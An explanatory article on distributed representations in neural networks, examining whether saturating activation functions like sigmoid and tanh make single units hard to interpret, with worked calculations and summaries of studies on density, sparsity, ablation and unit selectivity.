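# Distributed representations under saturating activation functions, and why single neurons are hard to read

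## Units, activation functions and distributed representations

In an artificial neural network, a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units to represent each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A local representation uses one dedicated unit for each thing. Inspecting units one at a time to find out what a trained network has learned suits a local representation but may fail on a distributed one.

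One explanation for why single units are hard to read is based on the activation function, the fixed curve that turns a unit's input into its output. The sigmoid curve, which was common in the networks of the 1980s and is still used in some recurrent networks, always stays above zero and never rises above one. According to this explanation, a layer of sigmoid units spreads its information across all of them, so each unit carries only a little.

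### Units and layers

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through the activation function f:

h = f(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

or h = f(wx + b) for short. The sum z is the unit's preactivation and the output h is its activation. Training changes the weights and the bias and leaves f alone. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Their activations, listed in order, make up a vector, and the next layer takes that whole vector as its input. Without f the depth of the network would gain nothing, because, as Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out, a sequence of linear transformations is still a linear transformation.

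In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) calculate the outputs of a layer of three units. The previous layer supplies the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias, so its preactivation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The other two units have preactivations of 1.574 and −3.018. Feucht and Bau use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero, and obtain the outputs 0.67, 1.57 and 0. A sigmoid would instead give 0.66, 0.83 and 0.05, and tanh would give 0.58, 0.92 and −1.00. Under ReLU, the third unit contributes nothing to the next layer, whatever weights that layer gives it. Under the sigmoid it still contributes a little, and under tanh its output has the largest absolute value of the three.

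### Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU

| Function | Formula | Outputs | Slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | between 0 and 1 | h(1 − h) | 0.25, at z = 0 |
| tanh | (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) | between −1 and 1 | 1 − h² | 1, at z = 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 and above | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 1 |

Differentiating the sigmoid gives its slope, e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))². This equals h(1 − h), since h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − h = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)). The slope peaks at 0.25, when h = 0.5. At z = 5, the output is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.007, less than 3% of its peak. Such a unit is saturated, meaning its output is so near a limit that changing the input hardly changes the output. Sigmoid and tanh saturate at both large positive and large negative inputs. ReLU is completely flat below zero but has no cap above it, so Goldberg's statement that ReLU does not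 saturate is right only for positive inputs.

Training depends on the slopes of activation functions. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to find how each weight should change, multiplying by the slope of every unit on the way. They needed a function with a usable derivative. A hard on/off threshold has none, and a linear function makes hidden layers (those between input and output) pointless, so in most of their experiments they used the sigmoid, which they called the "logistic activation function". They noticed that weights change most in units near the middle of their range, and that a sigmoid unit would need infinitely large weights to output exactly 0 or 1, so they usually trained towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

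Sigmoid and tanh are the same curve on different scales. Multiplying the top and bottom of tanh(z/2) by suitable powers of e gives

tanh(z/2) = (1 − e^(−z)) / (1 + e^(−z)) = 2 / (1 + e^(−z)) − 1 = 2σ(z) − 1

where σ is the sigmoid, so σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). Any network with a sigmoid layer therefore has an exact twin with a tanh layer. To build it, one halves the weights and biases going into the layer, halves the weights coming out, and adds half the sum of the original outgoing weights to each bias in the next layer. The twins give identical answers to every input. Yet a unit with a preactivation of zero outputs 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second, so an argument that rests on sigmoid outputs lying above zero does not automatically carry over to tanh, although both curves saturate.

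### Gates in recurrent networks

Both curves work side by side in two kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network keeps a vector called the cell state, c. At every step sigmoid units called gates produce numbers between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies other quantities by them. The forget gate f scales the old cell state, the input gate i scales a new candidate value g that comes out of a tanh, and the output gate o scales what leaves the cell:

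cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g and hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

An LSTM's output h stays between −1 and 1, but its cell state c has no such limit. If the input gate, forget gate and candidate all stay close to 1, c grows by almost 1 at each step and can reach nearly 100 after 100 steps. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network has no separate cell state. Its update gate u mixes the old state with a tanh candidate g, hₜ = (1 − u) · hₜ₋₁ + u · g, while a reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. A weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1, so a GRU's state stays in that range if it starts there. The term "saturating network" therefore accurately describes a GRU and an LSTM's gates and outputs, but not an LSTM's cell state.

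### Local and distributed codes

A small network from Rumelhart and colleagues shows the two kinds of representation next to each other. It has eight input units, three hidden sigmoid units and eight output units. Each of eight patterns switches on a single input unit, and the network must switch on the matching output unit. After training, the hidden layer had these values:

| Pattern | Input layer (local) | Hidden layer (distributed) |
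|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.5, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1, 0, 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

The third input unit is on only for pattern 3, but the first hidden unit is fully on for patterns 3, 4 and 7, which have nothing in common. The three hidden values together identify the pattern. Because eight patterns had to pass through three hidden units, on/off units would also have had to represent them in combination, so the sigmoid did not force this arrangement.

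### Hinton's account

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out the theory in a 1984 technical report at Carnegie Mellon University. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) turned it into a chapter, *Distributed Representations*, in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that also contained the chapter on backpropagation. According to a retrospective by Rogers and McClelland, the collection challenged the symbol-processing approach that then dominated the study of cognition and proposed a framework inspired by neurons instead.

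Hinton and colleagues valued distributed representations mainly because they help networks generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so its predictions about gorillas change too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes restrict the association to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. In a local scheme, where each animal has its own unit, learning about chimpanzees does not affect predictions about gorillas unless the designer adds an extra mechanism.

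Distributed representations were also attractive because they resist damage. The chapter reports a network that learned to link 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary sets of meaning elements through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words. It reached 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers removed one intermediate unit, the error rate typically rose slightly for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers also added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially.

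The third argument was efficiency. An on/off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time; a unit that is on once in a hundred cases conveys about 0.08 bits. Broadly tuned units also locate features more precisely than narrow ones. If n units each respond to a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions, and the zones overlap, accuracy grows in proportion to n · r^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius improves it 32-fold. With one unit per small separate zone, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. Hinton and colleagues called the overlapping scheme coarse coding and noted that it breaks down when many features crowd together in the same region, because the active units then no longer show which combination is present.

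Their calculation for words shows how little a unit need reveal on its own. Let each intermediate unit respond to a set of w words, let u such units be active for the current word, and let an element of meaning come on only if all of them support it. If a proportion p of words share that element, the chance that it comes on wrongly is

[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10, this probability is about 13 in a million. Each of the ten units alone is consistent with forty words, but the ten together rarely produce an error.

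The worry about reading single units goes back to Hinton and colleagues, who conceded that local units make it easier to know what the parts of a network stand for. They still recommended distributed representations because these use units efficiently. Their efficiency arguments assume units that are either on or off, and don't depend on the shape of a saturating activation function.

### A distributed code with readable units

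Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a sigmoid network whose units turned out to be fairly easy to read. The network learned two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to name the relative or relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. The input for the person then passed through six sigmoid units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, the network got all four remaining facts right in one run and three of them right in a second run.

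The six units learned a distributed code for people, yet Hinton could tell from the weights which categories several of them encoded, though the network was never given these categories. One unit mainly encoded whether the person was English or Italian, which most of the others did not encode. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

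"Distributed" can describe how a network represents a whole item or how it represents a feature, meaning a property of the input. The representation of Colin was spread over six units, but the feature of nationality sat largely on one. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks whether a network has a unit for the combination "big, yellow, Volkswagen". It could do without one if it had a unit for each of the three properties. The car's representation would then be distributed, but each unit in it would be readable. Single units become hard to read when the features themselves are distributed, so that many units carry each feature and each unit helps to carry many features.

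In the family-tree study, weight decay could also spread a representation across units, independently of saturation. To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, which in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a weight w equally between two units halves the penalty, from w² to ½w². Hinton observed that this sometimes led two units to develop very similar sets of weights.

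### The claim in four steps

The claim that saturating activation functions hide the meaning of single units is a chain in which each step is supposed to lead to the next:

1. Layers of sigmoid units are densely active, meaning that on most inputs most units have outputs well away from zero.
2. With so many units active at once, each contributes only weakly to what the next layer computes.
3. Since each unit adds a little to many results, each appears to be involved in many concepts.
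4. Features therefore cannot be read from single units.

The first step can be checked by measurement, and it applies more directly to the sigmoid than to tanh, whose outputs centre on zero. The second does not follow from the first alone, because a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by an outgoing weight, and weights can differ greatly between units in the same layer. The third moves from what a unit does to how it looks to an observer. The family-tree network is a counterexample to the last step, though it is a very small network. Even if all four steps held, saturation might not be the main reason units are hard to read. Networks can also represent more features than they have units by using overlapping directions (superposition), which does not require a ceiling on any unit's output.

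## Why layers of sigmoid units are densely active

A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its preactivation is 0 and never outputs exactly 0; even at a preactivation of −5, it outputs 0.007. A ReLU unit whose preactivations are distributed symmetrically around 0 outputs exactly 0 for half of all inputs. The first step of the claim, that sigmoid layers are densely active, is based on this difference.

### Dense, distributed and saturated

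Density is easy to confuse with being distributed or saturated. A layer's density depends on how many units are on at once. Whether the layer is distributed or local depends on how its units share features, and it is saturated if most of its outputs lie near a limit. A layer can be dense, distributed or saturated without being the other two.

Suppose a layer has ten sigmoid units, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and each unit outputs 0.6 when its digit is present and 0.4 when it is absent. This layer is dense because no unit's output is ever near zero, but it is not saturated. It is also not distributed, because each unit's output alone shows whether its digit is present. With larger weights, the same units could output 0.99 and 0.01 instead. The layer would then be saturated but no longer dense, because nine of the ten units would output nearly zero on every input.

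A layer can be distributed without being densely active or saturated. An example is a layer of 100 tanh units whose inputs each contain one feature. Each feature brings a particular set of five units to 0.5 and leaves the other 95 at 0, and each unit belongs to the sets of many features. No unit is saturated, because the tanh curve is steep at both values, with a slope of 1 at 0 and 0.75 at 0.5.

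A sparse layer of sigmoid units must be saturated, because a sigmoid output near zero is always near the function's lower limit. A dense layer may or may not be saturated, which counts against explaining density by saturation. A unit's output is near zero only when its preactivation falls on the flat lower end of the sigmoid curve, so a layer is dense when most of its preactivations stay above that end.

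### Two layers with Gaussian preactivations

A preactivation is a sum of many weighted inputs, so with random weights it is roughly Gaussian, and larger weights increase its standard deviation. For example, two large sigmoid layers might both have preactivations with mean zero, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one layer and 5 in the other.

Comparing them takes a measure of sparseness and a measure of saturation. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, use the average activation fraction. For N inputs and m units, it is

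A = (number of input–unit pairs with h > δ) / (N × m)

where δ is a threshold, which they set to 0 for ReLU and 0.1 for the sigmoid. A low value means a sparse layer. Because A averages over inputs and units together, it gives both the average share of units active on one input (population sparseness) and the average share of inputs that activate one unit (lifetime sparseness).

One measure of saturation is the share of outputs within 0.05 of either limit. Such cut-offs are conventions, and they have to differ between activation functions. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), for example, counts tanh units as saturated near −1 or 1 and ReLU units as saturated near zero.

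| Sigmoid layer | Mean output | Active (h > 0.1) | Saturated (h < 0.05 or h > 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivations with mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| Preactivations with mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 0.50 | 67% | 56% |
| Preactivations with mean −4, standard deviation 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% | 85% |

With a standard deviation of 1, about 68% of preactivations lie between −1 and 1, so 68% of outputs lie between 0.27 and 0.73. An output above 0.95 requires a preactivation above ln 19, or about 2.94, which is almost three standard deviations from the mean. With a standard deviation of 5, a preactivation of 2.94 is 0.59 standard deviations from the mean, so 28% of outputs lie above 0.95 and 28% below 0.05. Both layers are dense, although the first gives graded outputs and the second gives nearly binary ones. The third layer in the table is sparse because of its large negative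 bias.

A ReLU layer with zero-mean preactivations has an activation fraction of 50%, whatever their standard deviation. The difference between this and the sigmoid figures depends on the sigmoid threshold δ. If δ were 0.5, both zero-mean sigmoid layers would also have an activation fraction of 50%.

The tanh version of the first layer gives the same answers, but its outputs are centred on zero. Even so, 84% of them are more than 0.1 away from zero. The tanh curve is steepest at zero, so only a narrow band of preactivations produces a small output, and tanh layers therefore tend to be dense as well.

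### From random weights to trained ones

Before training, sigmoid networks usually resemble the graded layer. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, used a common initialization that sets all biases to zero and draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the size of the previous layer. Each weight has variance 1/(3n). If the inputs have variance 1, the preactivations in the first hidden layer have variance n × 1/(3n) = 1/3 and standard deviation 0.58, so about 68% of the sigmoid outputs lie between 0.36 and 0.64.

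The second hidden layer receives the first layer's outputs, which are all fairly close to 0.5, and about 68% of its outputs lie between 0.43 and 0.57. Most of that spread comes from fixed differences between units. When the input changes, a typical second-layer output moves by only about 0.02. Every unit in this layer is active on every input, but hardly any of that activity depends on the input.

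Training can turn a graded layer into a nearly binary one. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) analyses a network with a single hidden layer of 2,047 tanh units, trained to remove noise from 17 × 17 pixel image patches. With random weights, the hidden outputs cluster around zero. After training, almost all of them lie close to −1 or 1. Units with a mean output near zero are at 1 on about half of the inputs and at −1 on the rest, so the layer is saturated without being sparse. As in the Gaussian calculation, the trained units saturate because their large incoming weights give the preactivations a high variance. Saturation helped the network remove noise, because the flat ends of the tanh curve absorb small disturbances. When the researchers fed the network pure noise and left out the tanh step, the output was noisier than the input.

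A small slope shows that a sigmoid unit is saturated, but not whether it is on or off, because the slope h(1 − h) is the same at an output of 0.98 as at 0.02. In *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013) studied speech recognition networks with up to nine hidden layers, most with 2,048 sigmoid units each. They found that the slope was typically far below its maximum of 0.25 and inferred that a large percentage of the units were inactive. The small slopes do not justify that inference, so they are not evidence against dense activity. They do support the paper's main point, that small changes in the input tend to shrink from layer to layer.

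### Saturation in deep sigmoid networks

Glorot and Bengio studied why deep networks trained so poorly from random weights. They built networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In the main task, the networks had to classify synthetic 32 × 32 pixel images by which of nine combinations of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses they showed, with one or two shapes per image. During training, they tracked the outputs of every hidden layer on the same 300 test images.

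In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell almost to 0 very early in training. The three layers below had mean outputs above 0.5, and the means were higher in layers closer to the output layer. This state lasted until about the hundredth pass (epoch) of training, when the top layer slowly came out of saturation and the first hidden layer began to saturate. In a network with five hidden layers, the top layer stayed saturated throughout training.

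Glorot and Bengio suggested the following explanation. At first, the lower layers transform the image in a way that doesn't help name the shapes, so the top hidden layer's activity only adds noise to the answer. The output layer's biases quickly adjust to how common each answer is, and training then reduces the error by pushing the top hidden layer's outputs to zero. Tanh units can keep learning there because zero is the middle of their curve, where the slope is largest, but for sigmoid units zero is at the flat end, so hardly any error signal gets through to the lower layers, which need to improve. Unsupervised pre-training gives the lower layers useful features before training on labels, and networks that began with it did not get stuck in this way.

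The experiment gives mixed support to the first step of the claim. Three of the four layers were dense, as predicted. The fourth was nearly inactive for much of the training, although its biases started at zero and nothing in the training penalised activity. Its inactive units were off for every image, so they could not distinguish one image from another and did not form a sparse code. Because a low activation fraction may come from either selective or useless units, Arpit and colleagues separately count "dead" units, which no input activates.

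In tanh networks with the same starting weights, by contrast, the first hidden layer saturated first, then the second, and so on upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. At the end of training, the outputs lay mostly around −1, 0 and 1.

### Sparsity in rectifier networks

A year later, Glorot, Bengio and Bordes (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, argued for replacing saturating units with ReLU, partly to avoid dense activity. An estimated 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at any one time. In a sigmoid network with small starting weights, every unit is at about half its maximum, which they considered biologically implausible and bad for training. They also argued that dense representations are highly entangled, because almost any change in the input alters most of the units. With random starting weights, about half of the ReLU outputs are exactly zero.

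They trained the networks with a small penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) to encourage sparsity, then measured the share of activations that were exactly zero.

| Task | Hidden layers | Outputs that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3, ReLU | 83.4% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3, ReLU | 72.0% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 3, ReLU | 68.0% |
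| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 2, ReLU | 73.8% |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 1, ReLU | 28.9% |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 3, ReLU | 53.9% |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 3, tanh | 0.0% |

Because of the penalty, these figures do not isolate the effect of the activation function. ReLU does not guarantee a sparse layer. In the one-layer network for restaurant reviews, more than 70% of the outputs were above zero even with the penalty. The figure for tanh would be about zero whatever the network had learned, because a tanh unit outputs exactly 0 only when its preactivation is exactly 0. Counting exact zeros would also give 0% for a sigmoid network, even if all its outputs were close to 0.

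Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, made a fairer comparison of ReLU and tanh units. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units on 300 hours of telephone conversations, with no penalty on activity or weights, then examined the last hidden layer on 10,000 inputs held back from training. On average, a ReLU unit was above zero on 11% of inputs, while a tanh unit was above −0.95 on about two-thirds or more.

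A tanh output of −0.95 corresponds to 0.025 in the sigmoid twin of the network, so the twin would have outputs above 0.025 on the same two-thirds or more of the inputs. This is good evidence that a trained saturating layer can be dense even when nothing in training specifically encourages it. A network that starts with sigmoid units may not end up this way, however, because it may not learn the twin's weights, and Glorot and Bengio had found that sigmoid and tanh networks develop differently. Maas and colleagues also found that activity was shared less evenly among the units in the dense tanh layer than in the sparse ReLU layer. The standard deviation of how often a unit was active was 0.14 for tanh and 0.04 for ReLU.

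ReLU networks also made fewer errors in this study and in most of the comparisons by Glorot and colleagues. By 2017 ReLU was the most widely used activation function, according to the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (Hammad, 2024).

### Sigmoid units that stay nearly silent

A sigmoid layer does not have to be densely active, because a large negative bias is enough to keep a unit's output near zero for most inputs. In the third layer of the Gaussian table, where the bias is −4 and the weighted sum of inputs has a standard deviation of 1, the median output is 0.018, and a unit exceeds 0.1 only when that sum is at least 1.8 standard deviations above its mean.

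Sigmoid networks do learn large negative biases. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activations of a hidden layer. Designers usually regularise it, for example by corrupting the input, so that it cannot simply copy what it receives. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that the hidden biases tend to become large and negative under several kinds of regularisation. One of their examples is a sigmoid autoencoder for small patches of colour photographs. The negative bias keeps each unit close to zero unless the input closely matches the unit's weights.

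Arpit and colleagues worked out why this happens. The simplest case is a penalty on activity. If ρⱼ is the average output of unit j, a standard penalty with a target activity of zero is

−λ Σⱼ log(1 − ρⱼ)

where λ sets its strength. For small ρⱼ this is close to λ Σⱼ ρⱼ, a charge on the total average activity. Raising a unit's bias raises its average output and therefore the penalty, so each training step pushes the bias down. The reconstruction error may push it back up, but only with limited force. Under the simplifying assumptions of Arpit and colleagues, that force is at most 2σᵣ√n‖Wⱼ‖, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the reconstruction errors, n is the number of inputs and ‖Wⱼ‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. Whenever the push from the penalty is larger than this, the unit's average preactivation falls. For sigmoid and ReLU units, a sufficiently low preactivation means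 an output near zero. The argument fails for tanh, because a strongly negative preactivation drives a tanh unit to −1.

The theory was tested on autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs. With the length of each weight vector fixed at 1, the activation fraction of the sigmoid units fell steadily as regularisation increased. Without this constraint, the trend varied with the type of autoencoder and the data.

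Some of these autoencoders became sparse even though their training objective had no term for activity. A contractive autoencoder, for instance, penalizes how strongly its hidden units react to small changes in the input. For a sigmoid unit with output h, the penalty is proportional to (h(1 − h))²‖Wⱼ‖², which is just as small when h is near 1 as when it is near 0. In principle, the penalty could produce units that are nearly always on, so the theory does not guarantee sparsity, but the sigmoid units still became sparse in the experiments.

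However, a silent sigmoid unit is hard to train. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) points out that in both sigmoid and ReLU networks, outputs at or near zero occur where the slope is also at or near zero, so sparsity blocks the error signals that the lower layers need. In the Gaussian example, the average slope is about 0.21 in the graded layer and 0.026 in the silent layer, which has a bias of −4, so an error signal passing back through the silent layer is on average about one-eighth as strong.

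## Why weak contributions make each unit seem involved in many concepts

In a densely active layer, many units send signals to the next layer at the same time. According to the claim, each signal is weak, and this makes every unit appear to take part in many concepts. The ceiling on a sigmoid unit's output limits its influence, but so do its outgoing weights.

### How far one unit can move an output

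Take an output y that adds up the activations of a layer of m units:

y = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ

The numbers a are the readout weights. In a classifier, each class has its own readout weights and its own score y, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If unit i's activation changes from h to h′ while the other units stay the same, y changes by aᵢ(h′ − h). A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the unit can change y by at most |aᵢ|. For a tanh unit, the limit is 2|aᵢ|. The tanh equivalent of a sigmoid network has outgoing weights half as large, so its limits are the same. A ReLU unit has no limit, because its activation can grow indefinitely.

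Suppose a sigmoid layer has to raise y by 3. A single unit with a readout weight of 4 could do it by moving from 0.1 to 0.85. So could 300 units with weights of 0.02, if each moved by 0.5. The ceiling rules out only one of a ReLU layer's options, combining a small weight with a very large activation.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, turned this limit into a theorem about damage. They considered a network with one hidden layer that approximates some function with an error of at most ε′, for a user who can accept an error of ε. If the largest readout weight is w, the network can lose any n units without retraining, as long as

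n ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

The proof treats a lost unit as one that outputs 0. Since its output was at most 1, losing it changes y by at most w. With ε′ = 0.04, ε = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the network can lose any six units. The bound is tight because, in the worst case, the lost units have the largest weights and their outputs were all close to 1. On most inputs the damage is smaller, since many outputs are well below 1 and the effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel. The theorem depends on the limit on each unit's output, because a single faulty unit that can output arbitrarily large values can ruin the approximation.

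Units in earlier layers can influence the output more than units in the last hidden layer. Suppose a unit feeds a last hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units through weights of at most 1, and these units have readout weights of at most 0.03. The earlier unit can shift each of the 100 preactivations by up to 1. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.25, so each activation shifts by at most 0.25, and y shifts by at most 100 × 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.75, compared with at most 0.03 for a single unit in the last hidden layer.

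### An example with three types of unit

The next example has three classes, A, B and C, and three units. Each unit outputs 0.9 for two of the classes and 0.1 for the other.

| Class shown | h₁ (on for A and B) | h₂ (on for A and C) | h₃ (on for B and C) | Score for A: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Similarly, the score for B is h₁ + h₃ − h₂ and the score for C is h₂ + h₃ − h₁, so the network classifies every input correctly. But if the classes are equally common, someone knowing only that h₁ is on would find A and B equally likely. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) found in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that trained sigmoid networks can learn codes of this kind.

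The first unit is easier to read when it is off, because it is off only for C. Someone who looked only at what switches it on would miss this. Reading the off state no longer works with four classes and six units, one for each pair of classes, because every unit is on for two classes and off for two, so neither state identifies a single class. Adding the activations of the three units that respond to A and subtracting those of the other three still gives a score of 2.4 for A and −0.8 for each of the other classes.

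If the three-class layer has 30 copies of each unit, 90 in all, and the readout averages over the copies, each readout weight is 1/30 or −1/30 and the scores stay the same. When the input is A, setting one copy of h₁ to 0 lowers A's score by 0.9/30 = 0.03, from 1.7 to 1.67. (Setting it to its average output, 0.63, would lower the score by less than 0.01.) Each further copy of h₁ set to 0 lowers A's score by 0.03 and raises C's by 0.03. The network's output remains A until 27 of the 30 copies are set to 0.

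### Correlated, used or necessary

A unit can count as "involved" in a concept if its activation correlates with the concept, if the readout uses it, or if the output would be wrong without it. One of the 30 copies of h₁ has a correlation of 0.5 with the presence of A, 0.5 with B and −1 with C, and the readout uses it for all three scores. But the network still classifies every input correctly without it.

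A unit can correlate with a concept even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a copy of h₁ with zero readout weights would have the same correlations as h₁ but no effect on the output. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied the difference between correlation and use in multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 activations per layer. They ranked the units by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages. Two of the rankings came from probes, simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from the activations. A third compared each unit's average activation across the values of the attribute, such as singular and plural.

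The researchers then changed the activations of the top-ranked units and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The simple comparison did not excel in the probe tests, but it was better than the other two methods at picking units that the model used. The information that units encoded only partly overlapped with the information that the model used. Multilingual BERT is not a sigmoid network, so this gap does not require saturation.

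A unit can also be used without being necessary. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies a problem from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. If two components are each enough to produce an effect, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes components one at a time misses both. One cause can also hide a backup that takes over only when the first is removed, so the backup can't be found until then. The paper suggests searching over sets of components, although it is not clear where to look.

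*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy may explain why studies of single units have disagreed. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an ablation study of image classifiers in which removing one unit usually had little effect on accuracy. A unit's selectivity for one class did not strongly predict the effect of removing it.

Averaging over classes can make a unit's contribution look weak even when it is strong for one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing a single unit from an image network does little harm to overall accuracy, but found that it can cause a huge drop for one class. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points for one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. The paper also found that a unit's selectivity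 predicted the damage to particular classes reasonably well.

### Why almost every unit correlates with almost every concept

With enough data, a tiny difference in a unit's average activation becomes statistically detectable. Suppose a sigmoid unit's preactivations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a concept raises their average by 0.02. The sigmoid's average slope is about 0.21, so the unit's average output rises by about 0.004, one-fiftieth of the output's standard deviation. If the concept is present in half of 100,000 inputs, this difference is about three standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. Yet the correlation between the concept and the unit's output is only 0.01, so the concept accounts for one ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

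We should expect such small differences in a dense layer because, as Glorot and colleagues pointed out, almost any change in the input alters most of the units. A unit's average output would stay exactly the same only if these changes cancelled out. Shifts that stay below zero don't change a ReLU unit's output, so sparse activity removes some of these weak correlations, but a ReLU unit that is sometimes on can still have many of them.

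Even in a perfectly local code, each unit correlates with every class. Suppose there are K equally common classes and a unit is on only for class A. It is off whenever class B is present, so its correlation with B is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. Testing many unit–concept pairs also produces false positives. With 1,000 units and 100 concepts there are 100,000 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 5,000 would be significant even if no unit was related to any concept.

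A significant correlation is therefore poor evidence that a unit is hard to read. Selectivity is more informative, because it measures how far the unit's response to one category is separated from its responses to the others.

### Strong and moderate responses near the ceiling

Saturation also shrinks the difference between strong and moderate responses. Raising a preactivation from 4 to 8 increases a sigmoid output only from 0.982 to 0.9997. With a readout weight of 1/30, that increase adds about 0.0006 to the score.

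Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid keeps these inputs in the same order as their preactivations. But when activations are close to 1, the top input may have practically the same effect on the next layer as an input hundreds of places lower. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for preactivations above about 17, and tanh does so above about 9, so these inputs tie. Ranking them by preactivation restores the order, but relies on differences that hardly affect the next layer.

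Lan and Barner (2020), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability*, give an extreme example. They trained a small ReLU network to sort noisy versions of one image, shown in four orientations, into two classes. They then applied different activation functions to the preactivations that one orientation produced in the eight units of the first hidden layer. To compare the units, they turned the activations h into probabilities by dividing each unit's exp(h) by the sum of exp(h) over all eight.

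| Activation function | Unit with preactivation 215.7 | Unit with preactivation 45.3 | Unit with preactivation −222.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | output 215.7, probability 1.00 | output 45.3, probability 0.00 | output 0, probability 0.00 |
| tanh | output 1.0, probability 0.22 | output 1.0, probability 0.22 | output −1.0, probability 0.03 |
| Sigmoid | output 1.0, probability 0.18 | output 1.0, probability 0.18 | output 0.0, probability 0.07 |

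Tanh removes the gap of 170.4 between the two positive preactivations. The sigmoid also narrows the difference in probability between the strongest and weakest units from 0.19 to 0.11. By the same measure, the layer carries 2 bits of information about the image under ReLU, 0.47 under tanh and 0.16 under the sigmoid.

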